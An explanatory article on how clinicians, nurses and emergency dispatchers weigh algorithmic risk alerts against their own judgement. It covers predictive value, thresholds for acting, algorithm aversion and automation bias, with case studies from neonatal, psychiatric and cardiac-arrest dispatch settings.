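# How clinicians and other professionals respond to algorithmic alerts that contradict their judgement

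## What a discordant alert is and how to judge a dismissal

Decision support is software that gives a professional a score, alert or recommendation about a case and leaves the decision to them. Hospitals use it to pick out patients who are getting worse, child-protection offices to rank referrals by risk, and courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to return for trial.

Suppose a man had a bowel operation three days ago. A program recalculates his risk every hour from his blood results and vital signs. It now classes him as likely to need intensive care within a day and alerts his doctor. She goes to see him, finds him sitting up, warm and eating breakfast, and closes the alert without ordering anything.

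The alert was discordant, meaning that it contradicted the professional's assessment. Closing it was a dismissal, or override, because she saw the alert and did not do what it advised. An alert that nobody saw does not count as dismissed. To keep alerts from going unseen, some systems use interruptive alerts, which stop the user's work on screen until they respond. She may have had a good reason for the dismissal, such as how the man looked. That is private information, meaning relevant evidence that the professional has and the algorithm does not.

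The same click could have had other causes. Alert fatigue is a reduced response to alerts after exposure to many that were false or irrelevant. Algorithm aversion is rejecting advice from an algorithm that one would have accepted from a person. Automation neglect is a broader term for giving an algorithm's prediction less weight than its accuracy warrants, for any reason. Researchers have measured it in radiologists reading chest X-rays with AI.

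Professionals also make the opposite error, called automation bias. They follow an automated system's advice, or assume nothing is wrong because it gave no alert, when other available evidence shows that the system is wrong. The doctor would have shown automation bias if the man had been grey and short of breath and the doctor had moved on because there was no alert.

### The four outcomes

Advice can be right or wrong, and the professional can follow it or reject it.

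| | Professional follows the advice | Professional rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right** | Correct action | Mistaken dismissal |
| **Advice wrong** | Needless or harmful action | Correct dismissal |

Hospitals often know only their override rate, the share of alerts that staff dismiss. That figure combines correct and mistaken dismissals, the two cells of the right-hand column. Suppose a program produces 114 alerts in a month, of which 16 are right. One doctor dismisses the 98 wrong alerts and acts on the rest. Her override rate is 86%, and she has made no mistakes. Another doctor dismisses 98 alerts at random, without reading them. His override rate is also 86%, but on average he dismisses about 14 of the 16 right alerts. A low rate is no better as evidence, because a doctor who follows all 114 alerts has an override rate of zero and acts needlessly 98 times.

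Filling in the table takes more work than counting clicks. If a doctor follows an alert, treats the patient and the patient stays well, the alert may have been false or the treatment may have worked, and often the chart alone can't show which. Dismissed alerts are easier to score, provided no colleague intervenes, because the predicted event either happens or doesn't. The table also has no cell for a patient who gets worse without an alert, so a study that covers only alerts will miss the part of automation bias in which clinicians take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is well.

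### What an alert is worth

Sixteen correct alerts in 114 is what a fairly good program produces when the event is rare. Three measures describe a program's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event for whom the program raises an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without the event for whom it raises none. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that precede or correspond to the event they warn of.

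Take 1,000 patients, again invented, of whom 20 will need intensive care, and a program with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 80% of the 20, which makes 16 true alerts. It also flags 10% of the other 980, which makes 98 false ones. The positive predictive value is 16 out of 114, or 14%. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

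Prevalence is the share of all patients who have the event, here 2%. In a unit where 200 patients in 1,000 will need intensive care, the same program produces 160 true alerts and 80 false ones, so 67% of its alerts are true. A doctor therefore cannot judge how seriously to take an alert from the vendor's sensitivity and specificity alone; she also needs to know how common the event is among her own patients.

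When 14% of alerts are correct, someone who automatically dismisses every alert is right six times out of seven but misses all 16 patients whom the program correctly flagged. Whether a doctor can do better depends on what she learns at the bedside. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing how often a finding occurs in patients who have the event by how often it occurs in those who do not. If 20% of the patients who will need intensive care look well on examination, and 80% of the others do, a reassuring examination has a likelihood ratio of 0.25.

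Before the examination, the odds that the alert is true are 16 to 98, or about 0.163. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 0.25 gives odds of 0.041, a probability of about 4%. Counting patients gives the same answer: roughly 3 of the 16 true alerts and 78 of the 98 false ones belong to patients who look well, and 3 in 81 is about 4%. The examination therefore lowers the man's risk from about 14% to about 4%, which is still twice that of the average patient on the ward.

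This step assumes that the examination is independent of the data behind the alert, both among patients who will have the event and among those who will not. If the patient's normal pulse reassures the doctor, but the program raised the alert despite having the same reading, she is counting one fact twice. If her examination only repeats what the program already had, the likelihood ratio among flagged patients is 1 and the risk stays at 14%.

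### When to act

A risk of 4% or 14% does not by itself tell anyone what to do. Call H the harm of acting needlessly and B the benefit of acting when action is needed, both on the same scale. If the probability of the event is p, acting brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. The benefit is the larger of the two when

p > H ÷ (H + B)

If acting in time does nine times as much good as acting needlessly does harm, the threshold for acting is 10%. The doctor should then act on the alert if the probability is 14%, as it was before the examination, but may dismiss it if a reassuring examination lowers the probability to 4%. If the benefit is 49 times the harm, the threshold drops to 2% and the same examination no longer justifies dismissing the alert. Each possible response also has its own threshold, because another blood sample is a small burden and a bed in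 intensive care is a large one. For this man, the sensible course may have been a second look in two hours.

A dismissal can be sound under the rule and still count as a mistake in the table, because the rule applies to the decision and the table classifies it by its result. If a doctor dismisses alerts when the risk is 4%, about one in 25 of those patients will get worse, and those dismissals will be classed as mistaken even though the policy was sound. It is more common for a careless dismissal to be classed as correct. Most alerts are false, so a doctor who closes them unread will usually be "correct".

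### Formula against clinician

Psychologists were arguing about whether expert judgement or mechanical prediction was more accurate long before hospitals had alerts. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) describe the earliest comparison they know of, a 1928 study of 3,000 Illinois parolees by the sociologist Burgess. For each man, Burgess counted how many of 21 factors pointed to success or failure on parole. Three prison psychiatrists did slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

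In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the 20 or so studies then available that compared clinicians with formulas. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians. (He scored one study for the clinicians, but he and Grove later said it should have counted as a tie.) In *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, Grove and Lloyd single out his distinction between ways of gathering data and ways of combining them. A clinician's impression can go into a formula as a rating, like any other fact, so the formula can use information that only the clinician had. The dispute is about whether the clinician or the formula should combine the data.

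The 1996 paper extended the count to 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The formula was more accurate in 64, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and 64 were ties, meaning a gap smaller than, say, 50% against 60% correct. In most of the studies the clinicians had all the information the formula had and more, and the formula never had more than the clinicians. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the average advantage of formulas at about 10%. These results are strong evidence about formulas in general but a weak guide to any one alert on one ward, so somebody still has to measure that alert's predictive value.

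Meehl recognised an obvious exception. Suppose an equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, and we then learn that he has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Everybody would drop the equation. The cast has a likelihood ratio close to zero. A weaker fact, with a ratio of 0.25, would lower the chance from 84% to about 57%, so he would still probably go.

Clinicians like the broken-leg example because it seems to justify any override. Grove and Meehl reply that clinician and formula are right equally often where they agree, so any difference in overall accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were usually right in those cases, they would beat the formula overall. They do not, so their exceptions tend to be wrong.

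The argument is good but proves less than it seems to. In the 64 tied studies, the clinician and the formula must each have been right in roughly half of their disagreements. Accuracy also counts both kinds of error as equal, and by the threshold rule they seldom are. The studies were included because each scored a human and a mechanical prediction, not because a clinician had seen the formula's answer and rejected it. Grove and Meehl themselves allow that many disagreements involve no special fact, only a clinician weighing the same evidence less well and less consistently. Deliberate exceptions might then be right more often than not, but errors from inconsistency could hide this in the overall results. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two. They wrote that if research showed that such exceptions help, clinicians should learn to overrule the equation occasionally,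 with a high bar for doing so.

A 1970 study by Goldberg suggests that inconsistency makes clinicians less accurate. He studied 29 clinicians who used a personality test to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic, and for each clinician he built an equation that imitated their ratings. Every equation predicted the diagnosis better than the clinician it imitated, because it applied the clinician's weights the same way each time.

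Grove and Meehl also collected 17 objections that they had heard from clinicians, and replied to all of them. Several come up again whenever staff explain why they ignore a score:

- **"We use both methods."** When the two contradict each other about one applicant or one patient, someone has to choose. A dean cannot both admit and reject.
- **"Statistics are about groups, and my patient is unique."** A patient facing surgery wants to know how often the operation works and how often it kills, and would not accept "you are an individual" as an answer.
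- **"The formula comes from another population."** So does much of the clinician's experience. A clinic that is worried can have a clerk tally hits and misses over a few hundred cases.
- **"Those results don't apply to me."** They may not, but a clinician who claims to beat the formula needs a track record to show it.
- **"The important facts are qualitative."** Anything that someone can write down, someone can code, and the question is again whether it improves the prediction.
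- **"Clinicians would win if they got feedback."** One study gave judges feedback over 861 trials and they still fell well short of a simple equation with four variables.

The reply about other populations calls for caution because it assumes that the formula's lead is large enough to survive some loss of accuracy. As the intensive-care example shows, a change in prevalence alone can turn a program whose alerts are mostly true into one whose alerts are mostly false. Grove and Meehl's argument therefore depends on the tally they recommend. Their account of why practitioners resist formulas is weaker. They suggest fear for their jobs, pride, attachment to theory and, above all, poor scientific training, but they offer these as plausible explanations and did not measure them.

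### What experiments show about trust

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) later measured the motives in *Algorithm Aversion*. They asked laboratory participants to forecast how well business students had done, using eight facts from each student's application. Before the forecasts that paid a bonus, some participants saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model alongside the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own and saw how those turned out, some did both, and some did neither. Each participant then had to bet on either the model or the human forecaster for all the paid rounds.

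The model forecast better than people did. Human errors were 15–29% larger in this task and nearly twice as large in a second task about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. In the first study, average confidence in the model, on a scale of 1 to 5, was 3.04 among those who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both the model's and the human results saw the model do better. Even they were generally less likely to bet on it, though the effect was not statistically significant in one of the four relevant comparisons.

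These participants had the same eight facts as the model, so they could not know anything about a case that the model lacked. They also had to choose once, for a whole series of cases, whether to rely on the model. The experiments show that people can reject good advice for a bad reason, but not that a doctor who has examined the patient is doing so. A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly, which is closer to the position of a professional who keeps the final decision.

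Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice (163 pounds; the truth was 164) and let them revise their guesses. Half were told that the advice came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. The study measured how far each person moved towards the advice. For example, someone who moved from 143 pounds to 152 covered 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.45. On average, people gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when told it came from other people.

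The two findings conflict less than their titles do. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in Dietvorst's control groups, who had not seen the model err, chose it more often than they chose the human, so the aversion in that study was a reaction to seeing mistakes. A hospital doctor whose alerts are correct 14% of the time sees such mistakes most days, which makes her more like the participants who had watched the model. Profession may also matter. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

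The photograph experiment also shows why it is useful to distinguish aversion from neglect. The advice was the average of 415 people's guesses and almost exact, so participants should have given it more than half the weight. They preferred the algorithm to the human source but moved their estimates less than halfway towards its advice.

Later reviews cast doubt on any general rule. A meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, summarised by MIT Sloan, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task does not call for personal treatment. Doctors and patients often think medicine requires personal treatment. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found that consumers had a small average aversion to AI, which depended heavily on context and, they argue, often on how researchers had set up the study.

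Evidence for the opposite error, automation bias, also comes from a mix of settings. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe it in aviation, monitoring tasks and medical diagnosis, and say that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. They cite an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

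The wish to save effort may explain dismissals as well as automation bias. Accepting was the easier option in that experiment, but on a ward it is often easier to close the alert, because following it means tests and phone calls. Bengio and colleagues also mention a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after three months of working with it. If that result holds elsewhere, long use of a tool could weaken the judgement clinicians need to dismiss alerts well.

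### Good reasons and rationalising explanations

An explanation for dismissing an alert is rationalising if the stated reason did not cause the dismissal or would not justify it if checked. A doctor may sincerely believe that she closed an alert because the patient looked well when, after a week of false alerts, she would have closed it however the patient looked.

In Grove and Meehl's broken-leg example, a cast justifies overriding a prediction that someone will go to the cinema, because anyone can verify the cast and nobody doubts its effect on the trip. Bedside facts rarely meet that standard, and they do not have to. A reason for dismissing an alert is good enough if it brings the risk below the threshold for acting. To do that, the fact must be true of this patient, not already counted by the program, and rarer, by a wide enough margin, in patients who get worse than in those who do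 not. "His pulse is normal" may be true, but it is not a good enough reason because the score already includes the pulse. "Clinical judgement" is also inadequate because it does not identify a fact that a colleague could check.

It is harder to establish whether the reason caused the dismissal, which depends on what the doctor would have done without it. Records sometimes help, for instance when a doctor's note reads "examined, looks well" but the log shows that she closed the alert within two seconds from another floor. Auditors can also compare the reasons prescribers enter for overriding drug alerts with the patient's chart. But a reason that matches the records may still not have caused the dismissal. Dietvorst and colleagues could identify a cause with some confidence because they randomly chose which participants saw the model err and did not have to rely on what participants said about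 themselves.

A hospital can test whether a stated reason for dismissing alerts carries information. It collects the alerts that staff dismissed because "the patient looks well" and counts how many of those patients went on to need intensive care. If about 4% did, compared with 14% across all alerts, the doctors are noticing something that the program misses. If the figure is near 14%, the reason carries no information, even when experienced staff give it. The test needs at least a few hundred dismissals, because a handful of cases can't reliably distinguish 4% from 14%, and staff must have recorded their reasons before they knew how the patients fared.

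## Risk scores in neonatal and psychiatric care

Outcome counts can show whether a stated reason for dismissing alerts helps predict what happens to patients, but finding out how staff come to believe one alert and disbelieve another requires observing them on the ward. Researchers who have done this in neonatal and psychiatric units describe staff weighing a risk score against other kinds of knowledge, such as the examination, laboratory results, a colleague's unease or a mother's remark that her baby is not himself today.

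Staff who rank these kinds of knowledge have decided in advance which to follow when they conflict. A nurse who always believes her own examination over the score has such a ranking, but one who follows the stronger evidence in each case does not, even if she usually decides against the score. The difference matters just as much for nurses who trust a deterioration score or radiologists who question an AI result, because only someone without a fixed ranking will respond if the tool becomes more accurate.

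### A risk score for premature babies

In *Decoding Risk*, the sociologist Claire Maiers (2016) describes her study of a neonatal intensive care unit that had a monitor she calls Horizon. The monitor uses an infant's vital signs to estimate the likelihood of a life-threatening infection within the next 24 hours, and it displays a score between 1 and 7. Maiers spent 60 hours on the unit over eight months, following doctors on their rounds and nurses through their shifts or watching from the nurses' station. She also interviewed 11 of the monitor's users.

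In what Maiers calls conditioned reading, clinicians judge the score by what they know of the particular infant. One of them described handovers from a nurse who had never looked after the baby and was alarmed by a score of 3. The reply was "it goes to 3 every night, don't worry". (The remark comes from "Christina" in one of her accounts and from "Anthony" in another. Both names are pseudonyms.)

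The reasoning is sound if the baby does reach 3 every night when he is well, because the likelihood ratio of a 3 then cannot be much above 1, and a 3 tonight is hardly evidence of illness. A medical review, *Diagnosis and Management of Neonatal Bacterial Sepsis*, adds that the predictive values of a heart-rate score depend strongly on how premature the baby is, which is another reason not to interpret a given score the same way for every infant. The weak point is the claim about "every night", because a few quiet nights are a small sample and are reassuring only if the baby really was well on each of them.

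Accumulative reading means considering the score together with other signs. Anthony told Maiers about a baby who had been fine until near the end of a shift, when most of his feed was still in his stomach and looked bloody. His belly was rounder and felt firm. Anthony was worried but could not say what was wrong. After he went home, the score jumped, the baby's temperature began to rise, and the night team ran a full set of tests for sepsis, the body's dangerous response to infection. The developers meant Horizon as an early warning, but staff rarely described it giving the first sign. They usually noticed the score after other symptoms or at the same time.

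Sometimes the outcome changes how clinicians understand a score they had explained away, which Maiers calls retroactive reconditioning. Bonnie recalled patients who got worse after the team left their treatment unchanged. Looking back, she could see that the score had been high, but the team had attributed it to something else, or it had been high for days and "just wasn't a big change in the trend". The second explanation is a conditioned reading that went wrong, because the team had taken the high score as normal for that baby. Nobody looks back in the same way at a baby whose score was high for days and who then went home well, so remembered cases can't show how often such readings fail.

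When the score and the bedside impression disagreed, staff usually relied on the impression to decide whether the score counted. Maiers explains in *Predictive data and experiential knowledge in the neonatal intensive care unit* that staff leave a score they distrust out of their overall assessment of the baby. Experience with the particular baby counted most. A nurse who knew the baby could calm a colleague who did not, and doctors asked nurses and even parents for their opinion, because both spend more time with the infant than doctors do. Terry, a nurse, said that many babies who are falling ill "don't act like themselves".

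Yet the unit officially ranked numbers above impressions, as evidence-based medicine tends to do, since it holds that treatment should rest on systematic evidence and above all on randomised trials. A nurse practitioner told Maiers that the staff were "very numbers oriented" and would want laboratory work to back up a suspicion. Staff might check on a baby because of a hunch, but they often could not justify a diagnosis with one, and Horizon gave them a number to support it. They used their experience to decide whether to believe the score, and then used the score to convince colleagues, and themselves, that their experience was right.

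### Whether the score deserved attention

Maiers does not name the real product, but her description fits HeRO, a monitor developed at the University of Virginia. In the early stages of sepsis, a premature baby's heartbeat often varies less than usual and occasionally slows for a moment. According to *Heart rate analysis in neonatal sepsis*, HeRO combines measures of both patterns with a measure of irregularity. A score of 3 means three times the average risk. In the hours around diagnosis, the babies' mean heart rate rose only from 159 to 160 beats a minute, while their mean score rose visibly. The monitor therefore gives staff information that they cannot get by looking at the baby or at the ordinary heart-rate display.

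*Mortality reduction by heart rate characteristic monitoring* (Moorman, Carlo and colleagues, 2011) tested a heart rate monitor that gives a risk score on 3,003 babies with a birth weight under 1,500 grams, in nine American units. The monitor ran for every baby, but staff could see the score only for a randomly chosen half. In that half, 8.1% of babies died, compared with 10.2% of the others, or one fewer death for every 48 babies whose score was visible. Proven sepsis was about equally common in both groups. Among babies who had it, however, 10.0% died within 30 days when staff could see the score and 16.1% when they could not, which suggests earlier or better treatment. Staff also took about 10% more blood cultures from the babies whose score they could see, but did not give them significantly more antibiotics.

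The result is open to some doubt. The trial's main measure, days alive and off the ventilator, improved by 2.3 days out of 120, which could have been chance (P = 0.08). Deaths were a secondary measure, and the confidence interval for the hazard ratio (0.61 to 0.99) only just excludes 1, which would mean no effect. Still, the trial gave staff a good reason to look at the score.

Even a high score meant a low absolute risk of sepsis, so it did not justify treating every baby who had one. The average risk of proven sepsis in the next 24 hours was 0.62%, and Moorman and colleagues found that predicted and observed risks agreed well. A score of 3 therefore means a risk of about 1.9%, and a score of 7 about 4.3%. A clinician who dismissed a score of 3 would be right about 98 times in 100, even without examining the baby. But sepsis killed at least one in ten of the babies who had it, so even a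 small risk justifies examining the baby again, while a course of antibiotics needs stronger evidence. Similarly, the trial taught staff to respond to a rising score by evaluating the baby at the bedside and considering blood tests, and the protocol required nothing more.

The same figure shows why ward observation cannot establish whether clinicians were right to discount a score. Suppose a unit has 45 such babies, each with a 0.62% risk of sepsis per day. In 60 hours of observation, a researcher would on average be present for fewer than one case. She could see dozens of clinicians dismiss a score of 3 without learning whether any of them had made a mistake. Interviews cover a longer period, but they capture the cases people remember and not how many high scores came to nothing.

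### Becoming another vital sign

HeRO was optional, and at first staff mostly did not use it. Kitzmiller and colleagues (2019), in *Diffusing an Innovation*, analysed interviews with 14 physicians and 8 nurses from the University of Virginia's neonatal unit, which had taken part in the trial. One screen served six to nine beds, and staff had to leave the bedside and sometimes stand on tiptoe to read it. They had been told what the score meant but not whether a change in it should alter treatment, and no senior colleague had experience of it to pass on.

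Managers and the research team then asked nurses to record the score every four hours, next to the vital signs, and to tell a doctor or nurse practitioner if it reached 2 or rose by 2. Fellows, who are doctors training in the specialty, had to report the trend on morning rounds. One nurse practitioner called recording the score "a turning point". Nurses came to see the score as another vital sign, so staff ask what might explain it, as they would with a temperature, rather than accepting or rejecting it.

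In *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine*, the monitor's developers stress that the trial's only intervention was to display the risk, with no alerts, thresholds or mandated actions. But if the rule about a score of 2 was in force during the trial, as the interviews suggest, then at least one of the nine units also had a routine that made people look at the display, and some of the benefit may be due to that routine.

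At first, some staff gave the score too much weight. A nurse practitioner said they did a "full blown workup" whenever it went over 2, and that many of these were unnecessary. This is probably right, since a score of 2 corresponds to a risk of about 1.2%. Over time, and by listening to senior doctors reason aloud, staff learned which rises to follow up and came to treat the score as a "piece of the puzzle". It confirmed impressions nurses were already forming and helped them decide when to speak up. Physicians came to expect nurses to cite it when reporting a concern.

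These interviews took place in early 2012, more than 18 months after the trial ended, with volunteers from the hospital that had invented the monitor. Moorman, who led the trial and has equity in a company that licenses predictive monitoring technology from the university, helped design Kitzmiller and colleagues' study. The growing acceptance they report is believable, but people with no stake in the monitor might have described it with more reservations.

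### Nurses and a violence score

In *Doubt or punish*, Carboni, Wehrens and colleagues followed a three-month pilot of a program that predicted violence by inpatients at two acute psychiatric clinics in the Netherlands. The study is also a chapter of the doctoral thesis by Carboni (2025), who spent 50 hours in the clinics, much of it in the nurses' stations. Every morning, staff received a spreadsheet that ranked patients by their risk of violence over the next 24 hours, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold. Managers wanted staff to discuss it at the morning handover, but the scores played no part in decisions at any point in the pilot. When a score contradicted their view of a patient, staff assumed the score was wrong.

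A nurse called Josh tried to explain the surprising scores. The patient with the fourth-highest score spent a lot of time in his room, which Josh put down to personality. The highest-ranked patient on another day had asked to be apart from the group, which Josh said had "nothing to do with violence". He suspected that the program reacted to the word "aggressive" even when a nurse had written "not aggressive".

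Josh's theory about the word "not" is plausible. The words in nurses' reports that the program treated as predictive included "aggressive", "offered" (probably of medication) and "colleague" (probably because nurses approach an aggressive patient with at least one colleague). A method that counts words and ignores their order can easily miss a negation. But Josh had not established that missed negations had raised these patients' scores. His remark about the patient who wanted to be alone is less convincing, since people sometimes ask to be apart from a group because they have quarrelled with it.

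The nurses had a stronger argument, because the program worked from notes they had written themselves, and those notes left out much of the context they gave aloud at handover. HeRO, by contrast, measures something that no one can see. Meehl would answer that a formula may still combine the recorded facts better than the people who recorded them. But it has to learn from reliable records of outcomes, and the nurses rarely reported violent incidents. Carboni saw one nurse come in, remark that a new patient had just spat in his face, and go back to his paperwork. The data scientist who built the program complained that it found words such as "hit" in the notes with no matching incident report.

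The missing reports also make it impossible to say whether the program or the nurses were right. During the pilot, the program flagged more than 500 patient-days, or over five a day, on which nurses had scored the patient below 3 on the Brøset violence checklist. The checklist gives one point for each of six behaviours, such as irritability or verbal threats, and a score of 3 or more calls for a plan to handle an attack. Carboni reports a disproportionate number of "false positives", though she also says that her study did not cover the program's accuracy. A low score does not prove that an alarm was false. Some nurses refused to fill in the checklist, and others said that there was a lot of copying and pasting. One said that his team had gone back and changed a patient's score of 6, which meant isolation under the protocol, because they saw the patient's outbursts as separate acts of rebellion.

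*Fairness analysis of machine learning predictions of aggression in acute psychiatric care* judges accuracy by comparing predictions with what patients then did. It reports an area under the curve of 0.812, which means that a randomly chosen patient who became aggressive would have a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not about 81% of the time. False alarms were more common for Black and Middle Eastern patients, for men and for people whom the police had brought to emergency care. Nurses would find it hard to detect this pattern by examining one surprising score at a time.

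The Dutch nurses also had reason to want a high threshold for acting. A flag could lead to several nurses holding the patient down for an injection, or to an isolation cell, and the nurses thought such measures were likely to make matters worse. The data scientist worried mainly about missing patients who would become violent, so she and the nurses could have agreed on every patient's risk and still disagreed about whom to flag.

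Algorithm aversion does not fully explain this, because staff were nearly as unenthusiastic about the checklist scores they had produced by hand. They did not bring those scores into discussions of aggression at handover either, although nurses sometimes used them when the ward was busy and short-staffed.

### What 7% disagreement means

*Machine learning model to predict mental health crises from electronic health records* (Garriga, Mas and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians in community mental-health teams in Birmingham disagreed with only 7% of the model's predictions. Every two weeks for about six months, four teams each received a list of the 25 patients with the highest predicted risk of a crisis within 28 days. Crises included emergency assessments and hospital admissions. The 60 clinicians, most of them nurses, filled in a form about each patient.

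The 7% is 65 of 935 forms, and it depends on how the form was worded. "Do not agree with assessment" was one possible answer to a question about whether the clinician would act. Another, chosen on 65% of the forms, was that the clinician was already managing the patient's risk, and someone who disagreed with the assessment could have chosen that instead. When asked separately about risk, the teams rated 38% of the patients as low risk, although the model had ranked all of these patients near the top.

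A "low" rating did not always mean disagreement with the model. In tests on earlier records, the model had a sensitivity of 58% and a specificity of 85%, and about 4% of patients had a crisis within the 28 days. Those figures give a positive predictive value of about 14%. Patients at the top of the list should be at higher risk than that, but a clinician could accept the ranking and still think a crisis unlikely. Even so, 7% is better read as a minimum for how often the teams and the model differed.

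In about one case in eight, the teams planned a phone call or visit to a patient they would not otherwise have contacted, according to Garriga and colleagues. One team found 71% of the predictions useless, while each of the others found fewer than 30% useless, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The teams believed the predictions had helped them try to prevent a crisis in 19% of cases, but the researchers could not confirm this because the teams had already stepped in.

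### Is the score lower-status knowledge?

Carboni concludes that professionals held risk scores "on a lower epistemic level than their assessment", meaning that they treated the scores as an inferior kind of knowledge. Staff might rank the score below the examination on principle, use it as one sign among several and often find it the weakest, or welcome it only when it agrees with them. Cases in which a score contradicted the staff and changed what they did help to separate these readings. Such cases should sometimes occur if staff use the score as one sign among several, but not if they have a fixed ranking or want only agreement.

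The idea that staff put their own judgement above an algorithm's on principle best fits the Dutch clinics. The scores changed no decisions there, and staff presumed an error before they had found one. But they may also have sensibly judged the program to be poor, and nothing in three months gave them cause to change their minds. To tell the two explanations apart, the hospital would have had to give the same nurses a score with a good record and see whether they came to trust it. The Virginia unit comes close to that test. Staff who had ignored HeRO came to rely on it as they gained experience, which they would not have done if they had put their own judgement first on principle. Kitzmiller and colleagues think that the trial's results may have reinforced this reliance.

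The neonatal evidence mostly supports the view that staff treat the score as one sign among several. But Maiers reports that clinicians who were worried about a baby might decide not to treat if the score indicated no impending illness. Scores also led staff to do things they would probably not have done otherwise, such as the early work-ups in Virginia and the extra calls and visits in Birmingham. *Redefining intelligence* (van Voorst, 2025), an ethnography of four hospitals, quotes a cardiologist who receives a computed list of patients to phone and describes the decision as a negotiation with a "digital colleague". It also describes staff who formally oversaw a system but trusted it naively and hardly questioned it, which is the reverse of the ranking that Carboni found.

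It is hard to tell whether staff welcome a score only when it agrees with them. Nurses in Virginia valued HeRO for confirming their impressions, Bonnie's team explained away a high score, and the Birmingham clinicians chose to keep on their lists patients they were already monitoring. But liking confirmation is not a bias, because it helps anyone who has to combine several uncertain signs. Staff would be biased if they looked for faults only in scores that contradicted their own view. Josh began his search for faults with the scores that surprised him. That is reasonable up to a point, because surprising results deserve more scrutiny, but a nurse who checks only those scores will collect examples of the program's mistakes and none of her own.

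Interviews are a poor way to detect this bias, because people give reasons that they can defend. When Carboni raised the staff's failure to use the scores at evaluation meetings, a senior psychiatrist became somewhat defensive. Researchers could better test for the bias by having clinicians write down their own risk estimate before they see the score, and then recording which scores the clinicians question, what they do and what happens to the patient.

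## Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen's emergency calls

Cardiac arrests in Denmark are better recorded than the violent incidents in the Dutch psychiatric clinics were, because ambulance crews report them to a national registry. Researchers can therefore check afterwards whether an emergency call concerned an arrest. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial that used the registry to test software that monitors emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher to a suspected arrest. The software recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, and sooner, but its alerts did not significantly change how many arrests the dispatchers recognised.

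In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood and the patient loses consciousness, so someone else has to make the call. In this trial the caller was most often a relative. A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can talk the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the chest compressions that keep blood moving until an ambulance arrives. Each minute without resuscitation reduces the chance of survival by about 10%, according to *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021). Copenhagen's dispatchers, most of them nurses and the rest paramedics, had been missing about a quarter of arrests.

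### The system and the protocol

A neural network transcribed the call, and a second program estimated the probability of cardiac arrest from the transcript. The second program updated its estimate every second, using everything the caller and dispatcher had said so far. The system could issue an alert when the probability passed a fixed threshold. In an example from Blomberg's team, a caller confirms that the patient is unconscious, which raises the probability, and then mentions blue lips, which raises it enough to trigger the alert.

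An earlier version of the system also used background noise. Agonal breathing, the gasping that often follows an arrest, is a strong sign of one, but passing buses and scraping chairs sound similar and caused many false alerts, so the team restricted the system to words. A dispatcher who heard gasping therefore had information the system lacked. The developers had also trained the system only on Danish calls, so a dispatcher who understood a caller speaking English or German had the same advantage.

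The alert read "Suspect cardiac arrest", according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Machine Learning Assisted Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Emergency Calls*. It was a non-interruptive alert, conspicuous on the dispatcher's main screen but not blocking other work. Under the protocol, dispatchers were to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. They were free to ignore the alert, but if they accepted it, they were to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately. Blomberg had introduced the system at four staff meetings, with an hour of training at each, and a pilot month gave most dispatchers a chance to see an alert before the trial began.

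### The result

Between September 2018 and December 2019 the system processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,847 of them. The researchers randomised 5,242 flagged calls, showing the alert in 2,581 and hiding it in 2,661. They then excluded every false alert, repeat calls about the same incident, calls in which CPR had already begun and a few other categories, which left 654 confirmed arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
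|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

The difference in recognition could easily be due to chance (P = .15). The times are stronger evidence that dispatchers made little use of the alerts. On average the system flagged an arrest about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised it, so dispatchers could have saved time in most calls. Yet those who saw the alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds after it appeared, and those who did not see it took 22 seconds from when it would have appeared.

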